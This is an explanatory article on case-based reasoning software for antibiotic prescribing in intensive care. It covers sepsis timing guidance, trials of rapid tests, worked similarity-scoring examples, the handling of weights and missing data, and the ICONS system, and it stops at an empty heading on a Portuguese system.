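# Case-based reasoning decision support for antibiotic prescribing in intensive care, and how clinicians keep the final say

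## What does an intensive care doctor decide when prescribing an antibiotic?

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by retrieving similar past problems and adapting their solutions. A decision support system is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or suggestions and leaves the decision to the clinician. In antibiotic prescribing, such a system can use case-based reasoning to find records of similar past patients and suggest a drug based on what those patients received and how they fared.

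Intensive care units (ICUs) treat patients whose organs are failing or close to failing, and they use antibiotics heavily. Pandolfo, Horne and colleagues (2021) report in *Understanding decisions about antibiotic prescribing in ICU* that up to 70% of ICU patients receive antimicrobial drugs, although up to half have no confirmed infection. Much of this gap exists because infections are hard to diagnose. Critically ill people often have a fever without an infection, and a viral infection, which antibiotics do not treat, can look like a bacterial one.

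### One patient, from suspicion to the last dose

A hypothetical 60-year-old man has spent five days on a ventilator after a road accident. Overnight his temperature rises to 38.7°C, he needs more oxygen, and his chest X-ray shows a new shadow. He may have ventilator-associated pneumonia, a lung infection that develops more than 48 hours after ventilation begins. He may also have a bruised or partly collapsed lung, which antibiotics would not treat.

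His doctor must first decide whether to start treatment at all. The fear is sepsis, which Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the current international guideline, define as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection. About 13 million deaths a year are related to it. In septic shock, the more lethal form, the circulation fails as well. The timing of the first dose depends on how likely infection seems and on whether the patient is in shock, as SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the Society of Critical Care Medicine's list of the recommendations, sets out:

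| Likelihood of sepsis or infection | Shock? | First dose |
|---|---|---|
| Possible, probable or definite | Yes | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour |
| Probable or definite | No | Immediately, ideally within 1 hour |
| Possible | No | Investigate quickly; treat within 3 hours if concern persists |
| Low | No | Hold off and watch closely |

The panel rated the evidence behind every row as very low in certainty. The man's blood pressure is stable, so he should have a drug within an hour if infection is the most likely explanation, and within three hours if something else is about as likely. No single test can settle how likely infection is, and the panel suggests leaving out procalcitonin, a blood protein that rises in bacterial infection, when deciding whether to start. *The evolution of sepsis care* (2026) says the new advice grades risk more finely than the largely two-tiered scheme of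 2021. NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* sets a simpler rule for emergency departments and ordinary wards in England, where anyone aged 16 or over at high risk should get broad-spectrum intravenous antibiotics within an hour of having their vital signs scored.

If the doctor decides to treat, the next decision is the spectrum, the range of bacteria the drug acts against. The doctor chooses before the laboratory has identified the organism, which is called empirical therapy. The doctor knows where the infection probably is, how long the man has been in hospital, which antibiotics he has already had, what earlier swabs grew and which bacteria are common on the unit, but several bacteria remain possible. *Biomarker-guided antibiotic stewardship in suspected ventilator-associated pneumonia (VAPrapid2)* (Hellyer, McAuley and colleagues, 2020) reports 70 confirmed cases of this pneumonia, with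 *Staphylococcus aureus* found in 26, *Haemophilus* in 12, *Escherichia coli* in 9 and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in 6. Flucloxacillin, a narrow-spectrum drug, kills most *S. aureus* but does not act against *Pseudomonas*.

A very broad drug would cover all four, and for years doctors learned to prescribe one. SCCM's 2026 guideline instead suggests covering a particular multidrug-resistant organism only in patients at high risk of it, for instance because they already carry it or have had long courses of broad-spectrum drugs. It also suggests not covering anaerobes, the bacteria that live without oxygen and make up much of the healthy gut flora, unless the patient has a specific risk such as an abdominal source. Hallie Prescott, the guideline's lead author, told CHEST Physician that depleting those bacteria has downstream effects associated with worse outcomes.

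The doctor next reviews the prescription, but has to wait for the laboratory results. Staff take samples of blood and, in this case, lung secretions, ideally before the first dose. Laboratory staff must grow the bacteria to identify them, then test which antibiotics work against them. Enne, Stirling and colleagues report in *INHALE WP3, a multicentre, open-label, pragmatic randomised controlled trial* that results from lung samples usually take 48 to 72 hours, and that culture fails to identify an organism in up to half of cases. For those two or three days, the doctor has to rely on probabilities, but is still supposed to keep reassessing the man and stop the drug if another cause of his illness turns up.

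If the laboratory reports an organism and the drugs that work against it, the doctor can narrow the treatment or drop part of it, which is called de-escalation. SCCM recommends de-escalation once those results are in, and more tentatively suggests it when the final cultures grow nothing. The evidence on safety is reassuring, though few randomised trials have tested it. *Sepsis in Frail Older Adults* (2026) cites a study of more than 36,000 hospital patients with sepsis that began in the community, in which de-escalation on day 4 was associated with shorter stays and no increase in deaths at 90 days. Doctors tend to narrow treatment in patients who are already recovering, so this association does not establish that de-escalation is safe.

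The last decision is when to stop the antibiotic. *Duration Matters* (2026), a review, reports that seven days is now enough for most patients with ventilator-associated pneumonia who are responding to treatment, where 14 was once usual. A difficult organism such as *Pseudomonas* does not by itself justify a longer course. When the right duration is unclear, SCCM suggests using procalcitonin alongside clinical judgement.

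### Two ways of being wrong

This patient could die if the drug misses the organism or arrives late. Treatment that is broader or longer than necessary can do slower damage, such as a drug reaction or an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea once antibiotics have cleared its competitors from the gut. Antibiotics also kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply, and those can pass to the next patient on hands and equipment. Resistant bacteria thrive in intensive care because of long stays, repeated courses of treatment, and tubes and lines that give bacteria a way in.

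The harm from undertreatment may show within hours, in a patient whose doctor everyone can name. Resistance caused by overtreatment appears months later, usually in someone else, and nobody can trace it to one prescription.

Antimicrobial stewardship is a hospital's organised effort to use antibiotics effectively while limiting resistance. In practice, it often involves a second opinion. In one ICU that Pandolfo and colleagues studied, a consultant microbiologist reviewed every patient with an ICU doctor six days a week. Another ICU held a weekly stewardship round.

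Stewardship teams also need a way to measure breadth. The World Health Organization sorts antibiotics into Access, Watch and Reserve. Access drugs, such as amoxicillin, are first choices for common infections and carry a lower risk of promoting resistance. Watch drugs, such as piperacillin-tazobactam and meropenem, carry a higher risk, and both of these are common in intensive care. Reserve drugs, such as colistin, are for infections that resist nearly everything else. The Antimicrobial Spectrum Index instead gives each drug a number for the range of bacteria it acts against. Adding the numbers for a patient's drugs gives a score for the whole prescription.

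The measures can disagree. Vancomycin is a Watch drug that acts only on Gram-positive bacteria, one of the two main groups, while the Access drug co-amoxiclav acts on many bacteria from both. Neither measure shows whether a drug will work against the organism in a given patient's lungs. They are most useful for tracking change. For example, *De-Escalation of Broad-Spectrum and Last-Resort Antibiotics in Critically Ill Adults* (2026) includes a German analysis that used the WHO classes to judge whether treatment had been narrowed in 145 stable ICU patients with a bloodstream infection. All of them had a narrower option by day 5, and doctors had taken it in 103 (71%).

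### How the decisions go in practice

To study how doctors prescribe in practice, rather than how guidelines recommend they should, Pandolfo and colleagues conducted 4 focus groups with 26 staff and 34 interviews in four English ICUs in 2018. Three of the ICUs were for adults and one was for children. In the interviews, doctors worked through two written cases of lung infection, one about starting antibiotics and one about continuing, changing or stopping them. Neither case had a correct answer. The researchers interpreted the replies as doctors weighing how necessary a prescription seemed against their concerns about it.

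Doctors usually gave more weight to a patient's possible need for antibiotics than to their concerns about the drugs. When unsure, they leaned towards starting or continuing treatment, and a minority would prescribe "just in case" even when they believed the patient did not currently need the drug. They saw the prescription as protection for the patient and for themselves. One consultant recalled being grilled in a coroner's court about why the team had stopped antibiotics, while nobody described having to justify giving them. Doctors worried about resistance, but saw it as a distant problem compared with the patient in front of them. Only 3 of the 35 clinicians interviewed raised side effects.

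The staff described withholding an antibiotic as bravery. Trainees expected to become braver with experience, but experience could also make doctors less brave. One consultant said that "you're brave until you're burnt and then you stop being brave", having recently missed a case of sepsis in a man who died overnight.

Prescribing also varied with the time of day and the unit's habits. In British ICUs the consultant makes the final decision, usually with a microbiologist's advice, but at night a trainee who is reluctant to wake the consultant may decide instead. Trainees said they prescribed more readily at night and preferred the broadest drug, partly because they expected the consultants to correct it in the morning. Two of the units discouraged prescribing before anyone had looked for a source of infection, while trainees in the children's unit said they reluctantly went along with broader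 and longer treatment than they would have chosen.

These findings are clinicians' own accounts, from those in four units who had time to talk, but they fit wider evidence. *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices of ICU physicians on antimicrobial use and resistance*, a scoping review from December 2025, found strong acceptance of guidelines among ICU doctors but no clear evidence that they follow them.

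### What faster tests changed

If uncertainty drives the extra prescribing, better information should reduce it. Two British trials tested this in patients like the man on the ventilator.

The VAPrapid2 trial ran in 24 ICUs between 2013 and 2016. Hellyer and colleagues took a lung-wash sample from each patient with suspected ventilator-associated pneumonia and, in half of them, measured two inflammatory proteins. Low levels of these proteins make pneumonia very unlikely. The laboratory telephoned the result about eight hours after sampling, on average, and advised the doctor to consider stopping antibiotics if the levels were low. Among the 210 randomised patients, the two groups did not differ significantly in antibiotic-free days over the following week, and the median patient in each group spent six of the seven days on antibiotics. Doctors followed the advice for four of the 17 patients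 with a low result.

The investigators blame prescribing culture rather than the test, with some reason, because these units had agreed in principle to stop antibiotics after a low result. Also, only 17 of the 81 patients with a usable result were candidates for stopping, so even full compliance would have changed the average only modestly. One of the 17 turned out to have pneumonia.

INHALE was a larger trial, and its test gave doctors more information. Enne and colleagues randomised 554 adults and children with suspected hospital-acquired or ventilator-associated pneumonia in 14 English ICUs between 2019 and 2021. For half of them, staff at the bedside ran a polymerase chain reaction (PCR) panel, which detects the genetic material of common bacteria and viruses without growing them. Results took a median of 1.5 hours, compared with 73.7 hours for culture, and came with an optional chart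 that suggested a drug for each finding, narrow-spectrum where possible.

Prescribing did change in this study. A committee unaware of each patient's group judged whether the antibiotics at 24 hours were active against the organism and not excessively broad for it. The antibiotics met both criteria in 76.5% of patients with the test and 55.9% without, a difference of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 28). Yet where the test or culture had found a possible cause, treatment matched the chart in only 30.5% of patients. Few patients in either group received a narrow-spectrum drug.

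However, doctors judged fewer of the tested patients cured at 14 days, 56.7% against 64.5% of the others. The investigators had decided beforehand to tolerate a cure rate up to 13 points lower, but the confidence interval extended to 15 points lower, so they could not show that the new approach was no worse. Chance may explain the difference, and the doctors who judged cure knew which group each patient was in. A later analysis found the gap among patients who had an identified organism and whose treatment the committee had approved. Of these, 55.5% recovered in the test group and 67.8% in the control group. Enne and colleagues call this "puzzling and worrying" and advise caution in using the test to narrow treatment. The finding also means that stewardship experts can approve a prescription without anyone having shown that the patient does as well on it.

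In *Machine says go, doctor says no*, a study within INHALE, Stewart, Enne and colleagues (2026) collected one-minute questionnaires from clinicians within 24 hours of 159 prescribing decisions and compared them with the trial's records. When the panel found an organism, 88% of prescriptions included a drug active against it. When it found nothing, doctors gave no antibiotic in 13% of cases (6 of 48). The 88% somewhat overstates the test's influence, because any active drug counted, however broad, and a patient already on meropenem would often have qualified with no change. Prescribing after a negative result was not always a mistake, because the panel covers only the lungs and a fixed list of organisms, and some of these patients probably had an infection elsewhere. Clinicians reported following the chart in about 60% of cases, but according to the records they followed it in 32%.

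*Guidelines vs mindlines* (2025), also part of INHALE, found much the same reasoning in interviews with 20 ICU clinicians. Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Reliance on rapid molecular diagnostics for prescribing decisions found to be inadequate* reports their approach as "Treat the patient, not the result".

Test results can influence doctors' decisions more than this. Stewart and colleagues cite ADAPT-Sepsis, a 2025 trial in which biomarker guidance shortened antibiotic courses in hospital patients with suspected sepsis. Enne and colleagues describe a single-centre trial of the same PCR panel in which 80% of patients tested with the panel received treatment directed by the result, compared with 29% of those whose doctors relied on culture. In that trial, a microbiologist also advised the doctors, in person or by telephone, on how to act on the result.

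## How does a case-based system turn past patients into a suggestion?

When microbiologists discuss antibiotics, they draw partly on their memory of earlier patients. A case-based system is meant to supply some of that memory in software. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, set out what became the field's classic framework. In one of their examples, a doctor examines a patient, remembers another from two weeks before, and starts from the earlier patient's diagnosis and treatment. The memory helps only if the two patients share important symptoms and not just, say, a hair colour. An experienced doctor makes that distinction easily, but for software somebody has to write it as a calculation.

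Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006), a review of the field, reports that this holds on average in simple settings and that experience in many real ones supports it. The assumption can fail for antibiotics because two patients with the same fever, X-ray and blood results can have different bacteria.

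### The four steps

Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. A doctor might want a suggestion for empirical therapy when a ventilated patient has a new fever.

A case is a stored patient episode, with a description, the treatment given and the outcome. In the retrieve step, the software compares the current patient with every case in the collection, called the case base, and picks out the most similar.

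In the reuse step, the software turns the treatments in those cases into a suggestion for the new patient. It can copy an old treatment or adapt it to allow for differences between the patients. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues single out medical decision-making as a field that commonly needs adaptation.

The revise step tests the suggestion in practice, mostly outside the software. The doctor accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion, gives a drug and waits. Aamodt and Plaza note that a medical treatment may take anything from a few hours to several months to succeed or fail. The case can enter the case base in the meantime, as long as it is marked as not yet evaluated. For the ventilated patient, the first real evidence is usually the laboratory result two or three days later.

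In the retain step, the finished case joins the case base and is immediately available for the next patient. Failures are worth keeping too, since they can help avoid repeating a mistake. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe how near-duplicates slow the search while adding little, although careless deletion can remove the only case that covers a rare problem. Hernandez, Herrero and colleagues built a system at Imperial College London in which the decision to keep a case depends on how reusable it is (*Data-driven Web-based Intelligent Decision Support System*, 2017).

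Each stored case must record the treatment the doctor gave, even if the software suggested another. If the doctor rejects piperacillin-tazobactam, gives meropenem and the patient recovers, crediting piperacillin-tazobactam with the recovery would mislead later searches. Intensive care makes this harder because a doctor may start one drug on Monday and narrow to another on Thursday. The designers must decide whether to record the first drug, the second or the whole sequence. The first drug is the natural choice for a tool that advises on empirical therapy, but a case base that holds only first drugs doesn't record the later narrowing.

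### What a case contains

Hernandez and colleagues store each case in five parts: metadata, description, solution, justification and result. The solution is the antibiotic treatment, including dose, frequency and route, and the result is how the patient fared. Aamodt and Plaza describe a justification as an explanation of why the solution suited the problem, which a later user or program can check against a new patient.

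The description is by far the largest part. *Point-of-Care Intelligent Decision Support System for Antimicrobial Prescribing*, a poster by Hernández, Herrero and colleagues on an earlier version for intensive care, lists about 20 bedside facts, including age, weight, allergies, diabetes, temperature, oxygen requirement, ventilation, kidney support, a central line and the infected organs. It also lists six blood tests, including creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation). Other fields record any organism the laboratory has grown and the drugs that work against it.

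The Imperial system calculates the similarity score from the description alone, mainly because the new patient has no solution or result to compare yet. Scoring on the treatment would also be circular, since the doctor would have to choose a drug in order to find out which drug to choose. After the search, the solution and result show the doctor what each similar patient received and what happened next.

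A search that supports empirical therapy should use only the facts that were available when the earlier patient's doctor had to choose treatment. An old case may record that *Pseudomonas* grew on the third day, while the new patient's samples are still in the laboratory. If the search used that result, it would compare a patient on day one with a patient whose diagnosis is already complete.

Hospital records have to be turned into cases before a case-based system can use them. *Towards Usable openEHR-aware Clinical Decision Support* (Kashfi, 2011) describes an attempt to do this in dentistry, for a tool to help with dry mouth. The patient's history, symptoms and test results became the description of the case, and the clinician's assessment, orders and actions became the solution. The clinic's database held more than 20,000 patient records, but only about 100 concerned dry mouth, and most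 of those lacked information on diagnosis and treatment, so two experts wrote 14 artificial cases. Intensive care units record far more about each patient, but their records can easily omit the reason for choosing one antibiotic over another.

### Scoring similarity

The software first compares the patients on one attribute at a time and then combines the results. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe the common method as a weighted average:

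**similarity = sum of (weight × attribute similarity) ÷ sum of weights**

A simple version gives each attribute a similarity between 0 and 1. For a number, such as age, it divides the difference between the two patients by the range of possible values and subtracts the result from 1. For a category, such as the source of infection, the similarity is 1 if the two patients match and 0 if they do not. The weights set how much each attribute counts, and dividing the weighted total by their sum keeps the final score between 0 and 1.

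The following patients are invented, and a real system would use many more attributes.

| | Source of infection | Ventilated | Creatinine (µmol/L) | Age | Antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patient | Lung | Yes | 180 | 68 | To be decided |
| Case A | Lung | Yes | 140 | 60 | Piperacillin-tazobactam |
| Case B | Lung | No | 100 | 70 | Co-amoxiclav |
| Case C | Abdomen | Yes | 200 | 66 | Meropenem |

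In this example, the range is 80 years for age and 400 units for creatinine. Case A and the new patient are 8 years apart in age, so the age similarity is 1 − 8/80 = 0.90. Their creatinine values differ by 40 units, so the creatinine similarity is 1 − 40/400 = 0.90. Source and ventilation match, so each scores 1.

Now suppose that an expert gives source a weight of 4, ventilation 2, creatinine 2 and age 1. The score for Case A is (4 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.90) ÷ 9 = 8.7 ÷ 9, or 0.97. The same arithmetic for the other cases, and again with all four weights equal, gives these results:

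| | Source | Ventilation | Creatinine | Age | Score with weights 4, 2, 2, 1 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Case B | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.975 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Case C | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

Case A is the closest match with either set of weights, but the second closest is Case B with the expert's weights and Case C with equal weights. Case B received co-amoxiclav, while Case C received the much broader meropenem. Case C resembles the new patient in age, kidney function and need for a ventilator, but had an abdominal infection, which tends to involve different bacteria. For the same patient, a doctor who looks at the two closest cases would therefore weigh piperacillin-tazobactam against co-amoxiclav if the software used the expert's weights, and against meropenem if it used equal weights.

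### Where the weights come from

An expert can set the weights, or a program can learn them from the cases. Kan's 2015 master's thesis at Imperial on antibiotics for intensive care, *Applying Machine Learning to the Development of an Intelligent Decision Support System*, used a grid search to learn them, which tries combinations of weights from a preset list and keeps the one that performs best. The best weights made the suggestions 1.7 times as sensitive, meaning roughly that the software found more of the drugs doctors had prescribed.

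A grid search quickly becomes unmanageable as attributes are added. Five possible weights for each of 4 attributes make 625 combinations, but five for each of 25 attributes make about 300 million billion. The search therefore has to be restricted to a few attributes or a few values. With a small case base, the chosen weights may also fit the quirks of those particular patients.

The best weights depend on how performance is judged. Kan aimed to reproduce what an expert would prescribe, so the weights reflect the facts that seemed to sway the prescribers, which may not be the facts that best predict which bacteria the patient has. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe choosing weights that minimise the harm from wrong decisions instead of their number. This seems a better fit for antibiotics, because missing the organism and prescribing too broadly do very different harm, though someone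 would still have to put a figure on each.

The ranges also act as weights, though less visibly. If designers set the creatinine range at 200 units instead of 400, every difference in creatinine counts double. The formula also treats a rise from 80 to 160 the same as a rise from 300 to 380, although the first may mark the onset of kidney damage and the second occurs in kidneys that are already failing. Designers can replace the linear scale with a curve or clinical bands, but this adds decisions that somebody has to justify.

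According to Kan, ICONS, an intensive care system from the 1990s, instead used the most important attributes, type of patient and infected organ, to sort cases into groups before comparing them in detail. One such group was kidney infections acquired outside hospital. In the invented example, a system like this would exclude Case C from the start, whatever the patient's age or creatinine. Grouping protects against irrelevant matches, but it leaves fewer cases to learn from and works badly when the doctor does not yet know where the infection is.

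### Missing values and the number of neighbours

Real patients' records have gaps, and the software can leave a missing attribute out of both sums, count it as a mismatch, or fill in a typical value. This choice can change which patient ranks first. For example, a Case D might have a record that shows only a lung infection. If the software leaves out the three missing attributes, Case D scores 4 ÷ 4 = 1.00 and ranks above Case A, about whom far more is known. If it counts them as mismatches, Case D scores 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 and comes last. Neither result is sensible, and a careful design might refuse to rank a case with so little information.

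A missing value can also be informative. For example, doctors often skip a lactate test when a patient looks well, so filling in the average value would make that patient appear sicker. Hernandez and colleagues tried to reduce missing values by drawing data from hospital databases and giving staff a form to enter the rest.

The designers must also decide how many similar cases to retrieve. The usual method, k-nearest neighbours, returns a fixed number, k, of the highest-scoring cases. If k is 1, the suggestion depends on one earlier doctor's choice, even if that choice was unusual. A larger k reduces the influence of any single choice but brings in patients who are less alike. In the invented example, a k of 3 produces three different drugs, so the software would need a way to break the tie, such as giving closer cases more weight.

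This method always returns k cases, even when none of them resembles the new patient. Alternatively, the software can return only cases that reach a minimum score. With a minimum of 0.70, it returns Cases A and B using the expert's weights, and Cases A and C using equal weights. If an unusual patient has no good match, it returns no cases. This matters when the case base is small. The Imperial system's first case base held about 80 cases, while ten yes-or-no attributes alone can combine in 1,024 ways.

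The closest cases may also resemble each other so much that they offer no real choice. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues report that designers of product recommendation systems could often make the results much more varied with only a small loss of similarity. A doctor might see five nearly identical patients on piperacillin-tazobactam as strong agreement, even though four of them add almost no information to the first.

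### Adapting the old treatment

The most similar case is not always the most useful. Case A scored 0.97 for similarity, but the new patient may still be unable to take the drug used in Case A.

Suppose the new patient has a serious penicillin allergy. Piperacillin is a penicillin, and so is the amoxicillin in co-amoxiclav, so the treatments in both lung cases are ruled out. Allergy has to be a strict rule that removes a drug however close the match, because adding it to the similarity formula would not prevent the error. If allergy has a weight of 1 and none of the stored patients was allergic, Case A's score drops from 0.97 to 0.87, and it still comes first. ICONS had such strict checks for contraindications, which are reasons not to give a particular drug, including allergy and pregnancy. After removing a drug, the software can move further down the list or substitute a drug from another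 family that covers the same bacteria.

Kidney function requires a smaller change. The new patient's creatinine is 180 and Case A's was 140, so the new patient's kidneys probably clear the drug more slowly. The drug can stay the same, but later doses may need to be smaller or further apart, because copying Case A's doses could cause the drug to build up in the blood. Kan left dosing out of the thesis, and Hernandez and colleagues handled it in a module separate from the case-based one.

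To adapt a suggestion to local resistance, the software needs the hospital's current laboratory figures, which are in neither patient's record. Case A may have done well three years ago, before resistance to piperacillin-tazobactam spread through the unit, and the same treatment may no longer work. *A Risk-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Patient-Specific Antimicrobial Therapy (iBiogram)* (Müller, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built on five years of susceptibility tests from 30,761 patients at one large academic centre. A case-based system could use figures like these to check each suggestion before the doctor sees it.

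Retrieving past cases does not require anyone to extract rules from experts first, which is why Kan presents case-based reasoning as quick to set up. Adapting those cases to a new patient does require rules, and Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues warn that collecting the necessary knowledge can take substantial effort. New cases keep arriving, which Kan argues keeps the method up to date with medicine, but old cases remain unless someone removes them or reduces their influence. A unit that sees few patients of a given type may therefore go on retrieving outdated treatments for years.

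Adaptation also weakens the link between the suggestion and the evidence. If the software replaces piperacillin-tazobactam with another drug, the recovery in Case A is no longer a precedent for the suggestion, because that patient never received the new drug.

### Why a good outcome does not prove the drug worked

Even if Case A recovered, that is weaker support for copying the treatment exactly than it seems, because the record doesn't include how the patient would have done on a different one. The patient may have had no bacterial infection, which is common among ICU patients who receive antibiotics. A narrower drug may have done just as well. The ventilator, fluids, or a second antibiotic that replaced the first on day three may have contributed more to the recovery.

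Collecting more cases does not solve this problem, because doctors do not hand out antibiotics at random. They tend to give the broadest drugs to the sickest patients. The invented figures below show what this can do to a comparison:

| | Recovered on meropenem | Recovered on co-amoxiclav |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 44 of 80 (55%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Less ill | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
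| All patients | 62 of 100 (62%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

Meropenem does better in both groups, yet co-amoxiclav looks far better overall because most of the patients who received it were less ill to begin with. Statisticians call this confounding by indication. Matching on similarity helps if the description captures how ill the patients were and the weights give severity enough importance. It cannot correct for signs the doctor noticed but nobody recorded, such as grey skin or a sudden change since the morning round. The bias can also favour broad drugs, if doctors choose them out of caution for patients who would have recovered on anything.

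Laboratory results are more reliable evidence than recovery. When bacteria grow, the laboratory tests them against several drugs, including ones the patient never took, so a stored case can show that a narrower drug would have been active against the organism. This evidence is missing when cultures grow nothing. It also doesn't show whether the patient would have recovered, as the INHALE trial illustrated when patients with committee-approved prescriptions did worse in the tested group.

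Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues note that most case-based systems store only the problem and the final solution, and assume that the solution succeeded. In medicine, that assumption would make every past prescription a recommendation. The Imperial poster describes a stricter system, in which the case base includes both successful and unsuccessful treatments and a clinician confirms the outcome. This gives the next doctor more information, but each confirmed outcome is still one clinician's judgement about a single patient.

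### How other methods reach a suggestion

The oldest alternative is a set of rules written by experts. MYCIN, from 1975, used rules to infer the likely organism and suggest a drug. *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* (2024) reports that it outperformed doctors in tests, but that slow data entry, the lack of personal computers and ethical concerns kept it out of clinical use. A doctor can read a rule and compare it with the guideline behind it, which is harder to do with a similarity score. But experts must foresee each combination of circumstances and rewrite the rules as resistance changes. Bosetti, Grant and Catho (2025), in *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, found that the systems in everyday use, including those in Britain's National Health Service, still relied on rules, while those that learn from data remained mostly experimental.

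A causal probabilistic network models how infections work. Its designers link, for example, a urinary catheter to an infection, the infection to a likely organism, and the organism to fever and culture results. Each link carries a probability, and each new finding changes the probabilities of everything connected to it. The software can then weigh a drug's chance of covering the organism against the drug's drawbacks. A case-based system doesn't calculate that chance, and a similarity of 0.97 between two patients does not mean that the drug has a 97% chance of working.

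Kan judged that ICU patients have too many combinations of conditions for a network to model. The same objection applies to case bases, because an unusual combination will have few similar past cases. Hernandez and colleagues criticised networks for tending to recommend broad-spectrum drugs, but still concluded that a stepwise, probability-based approach would be better suited than case retrieval to the way doctors manage infection. They proposed combining the two.

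Trained predictors learn a general pattern from many patients, then apply it to each new one. *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection* (2026) describes models trained on prescribing and urine culture data from 93,906 patients to predict the results of treatment with 13 antibiotics. To rank the drugs, the algorithm also used choices that 49 clinicians had made in a separate exercise. In a simulation with emergency department data, it chose an Access antibiotic that was correctly targeted in 75.6% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the doctors. These were urinary infections outside intensive care, and no patient received treatment on the algorithm's advice. A case-based system can start with far fewer patients and can show the doctor which ones it used. The distinction is not sharp, because once a program learns the weights from data, as Kan's did, its similarity formula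 is itself a simple trained predictor.

The newest approach gives a large language model documents to consult before it answers. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge and Reasoning Augmented Learning for Language Model Assisted Antimicrobial Decision Support*, split a Beijing hospital's antimicrobial guidance into about 4,000 passages. For each question, their software retrieves up to three passages using a weighted sum of three text-matching scores, much like the similarity formula. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. On 123 antimicrobial cases from the same hospital, retrieval raised the basic model's score from 0.748 to 0.819. On 100 published cases from the medical journal JAMA, which covered much more than antibiotics, retrieval lowered the score from 0.509 to 0.467. Li and colleagues suggest that the local guidance may have differed from the guidelines behind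 the journal's answers. A case base from one hospital could work less well at other hospitals for a similar reason, since it reflects the first hospital's bacteria and prescribing habits.

A language model could also retrieve past patients instead of guideline passages. It would read the notes of the few most similar patients and propose a treatment, which would make it a case-based system in Aamodt and Plaza's sense. It could use details that doctors record only in free text, such as why they avoided a drug. However, the model would also adapt the past treatments to the new patient, and a doctor could not check how it did this as easily as they could check a weight of 4 for the source of infection or a rule that excludes penicillins.

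## Which systems have been built for intensive care, and do they fit the time available?

A doctor who suspects septic shock should give the first dose of antibiotics within an hour. A case-based tool can influence that dose only if the doctor has time to enter the patient's details, read the result and judge it while treating the patient. Groups in Germany, Portugal and Britain have built such tools for intensive care. The tools differ in what they store, when they give advice and how much information they show.

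### ICONS

*A Case-Based Consiliarius for Therapy Recommendation (ICONS)* (Heindl et al., 1997) describes a German program that ran on a personal computer and suggested antibiotics for intensive care patients. Work on it lasted about a decade, and the University of Rostock's publication list, *Publikationen zu "Fallbasierte Expertensysteme in der Medizin"*, includes ICONS papers from 1993 to 2003.

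*Prototypes and Case-Based Reasoning for Medical Applications* (Schmidt, Waligora and Vorobieva, 2008) describes ICONS, a system for empirical therapy that relied on medical background knowledge instead of laboratory results. ICONS worked out which bacteria to expect from the type of patient and the infected organ. It listed every antibiotic that usually acts against at least some of them, then removed those the patient could not safely take. Finally, it looked for single drugs that covered all the expected bacteria, or for combinations if no single drug did, and the doctor chose from the results.

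None of these steps needs a past patient. Schmidt and colleagues' main argument for adding cases is speed. Instead of repeating the whole calculation, ICONS could find an earlier patient of the same type with the same infected organ, take the list of suitable drugs stored for that patient and adjust it. It therefore reused earlier advice, not a record of what a doctor gave and how the patient fared. This avoided crediting a drug with a recovery it did not cause, but it also meant that ICONS could not learn from outcomes and that the quality of its advice was limited by its background knowledge.

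Within each group, the search compared patients by their contraindications, including reduced kidney or liver function. ICONS could reuse an earlier case only if the new patient had all of the earlier patient's contraindications. For example, if both patients had poor kidney function but only the new patient was allergic to penicillin, ICONS could copy the earlier list of antibiotics and delete the penicillins. If only the earlier patient had the allergy, the copied list would leave out penicillins that the new patient could safely take.

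The designers also planned for changes in resistance. *Case-based reasoning for antibiotics therapy advice* (Schmidt and Gierl, 2001) describes using laboratory results to periodically update the program's expected bacteria and resistance figures. The designers also wanted outdated cases to be updated or erased.

Memory was scarce in the 1990s, so the group tried to shrink the case base with prototypes, which are generalised cases that hold the features common to a set of similar cases. ICONS could then delete individual cases that added nothing to their prototype. Schmidt and colleagues tested this by adding 75 cases one at a time. Without prototypes, the program found a usable earlier case for 51 of the 75. With prototypes and deletion, it found one for between 12 and 31, depending on the settings. The deleted cases had few contraindications, which made them the easiest to reuse. When the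 program kept every case alongside the prototypes, it found a usable one for 52 at the best setting. Each case took up about 1.7 kilobytes, so a system built today would have no reason to delete any.

These experiments counted usable matches but did not test whether the drugs were right. The group evaluated the quality of the advice and the program's user-friendliness in a separate paper, *Evaluation of a Case-Based Antibiotics Therapy Adviser* (Schmidt, Steffen and Gierl, 2001).

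Another part of ICONS came closer to learning from patients' histories. It compared a patient's kidney function over the last seven days with that of earlier patients, and showed the doctor how the earlier patients' kidneys did over the following three days. In one example, the most similar earlier patient had developed kidney failure, which the doctor could take as a warning.

ICONS mostly saved computing time. A modern computer could probably run the full calculation instantly, so the original reason for using cases has largely gone. The doctor's time is harder to save, although ICONS required fairly little of it. The system needed the type of patient, the organ and the contraindications, and it returned a list of treatments.

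### The Portuguese system

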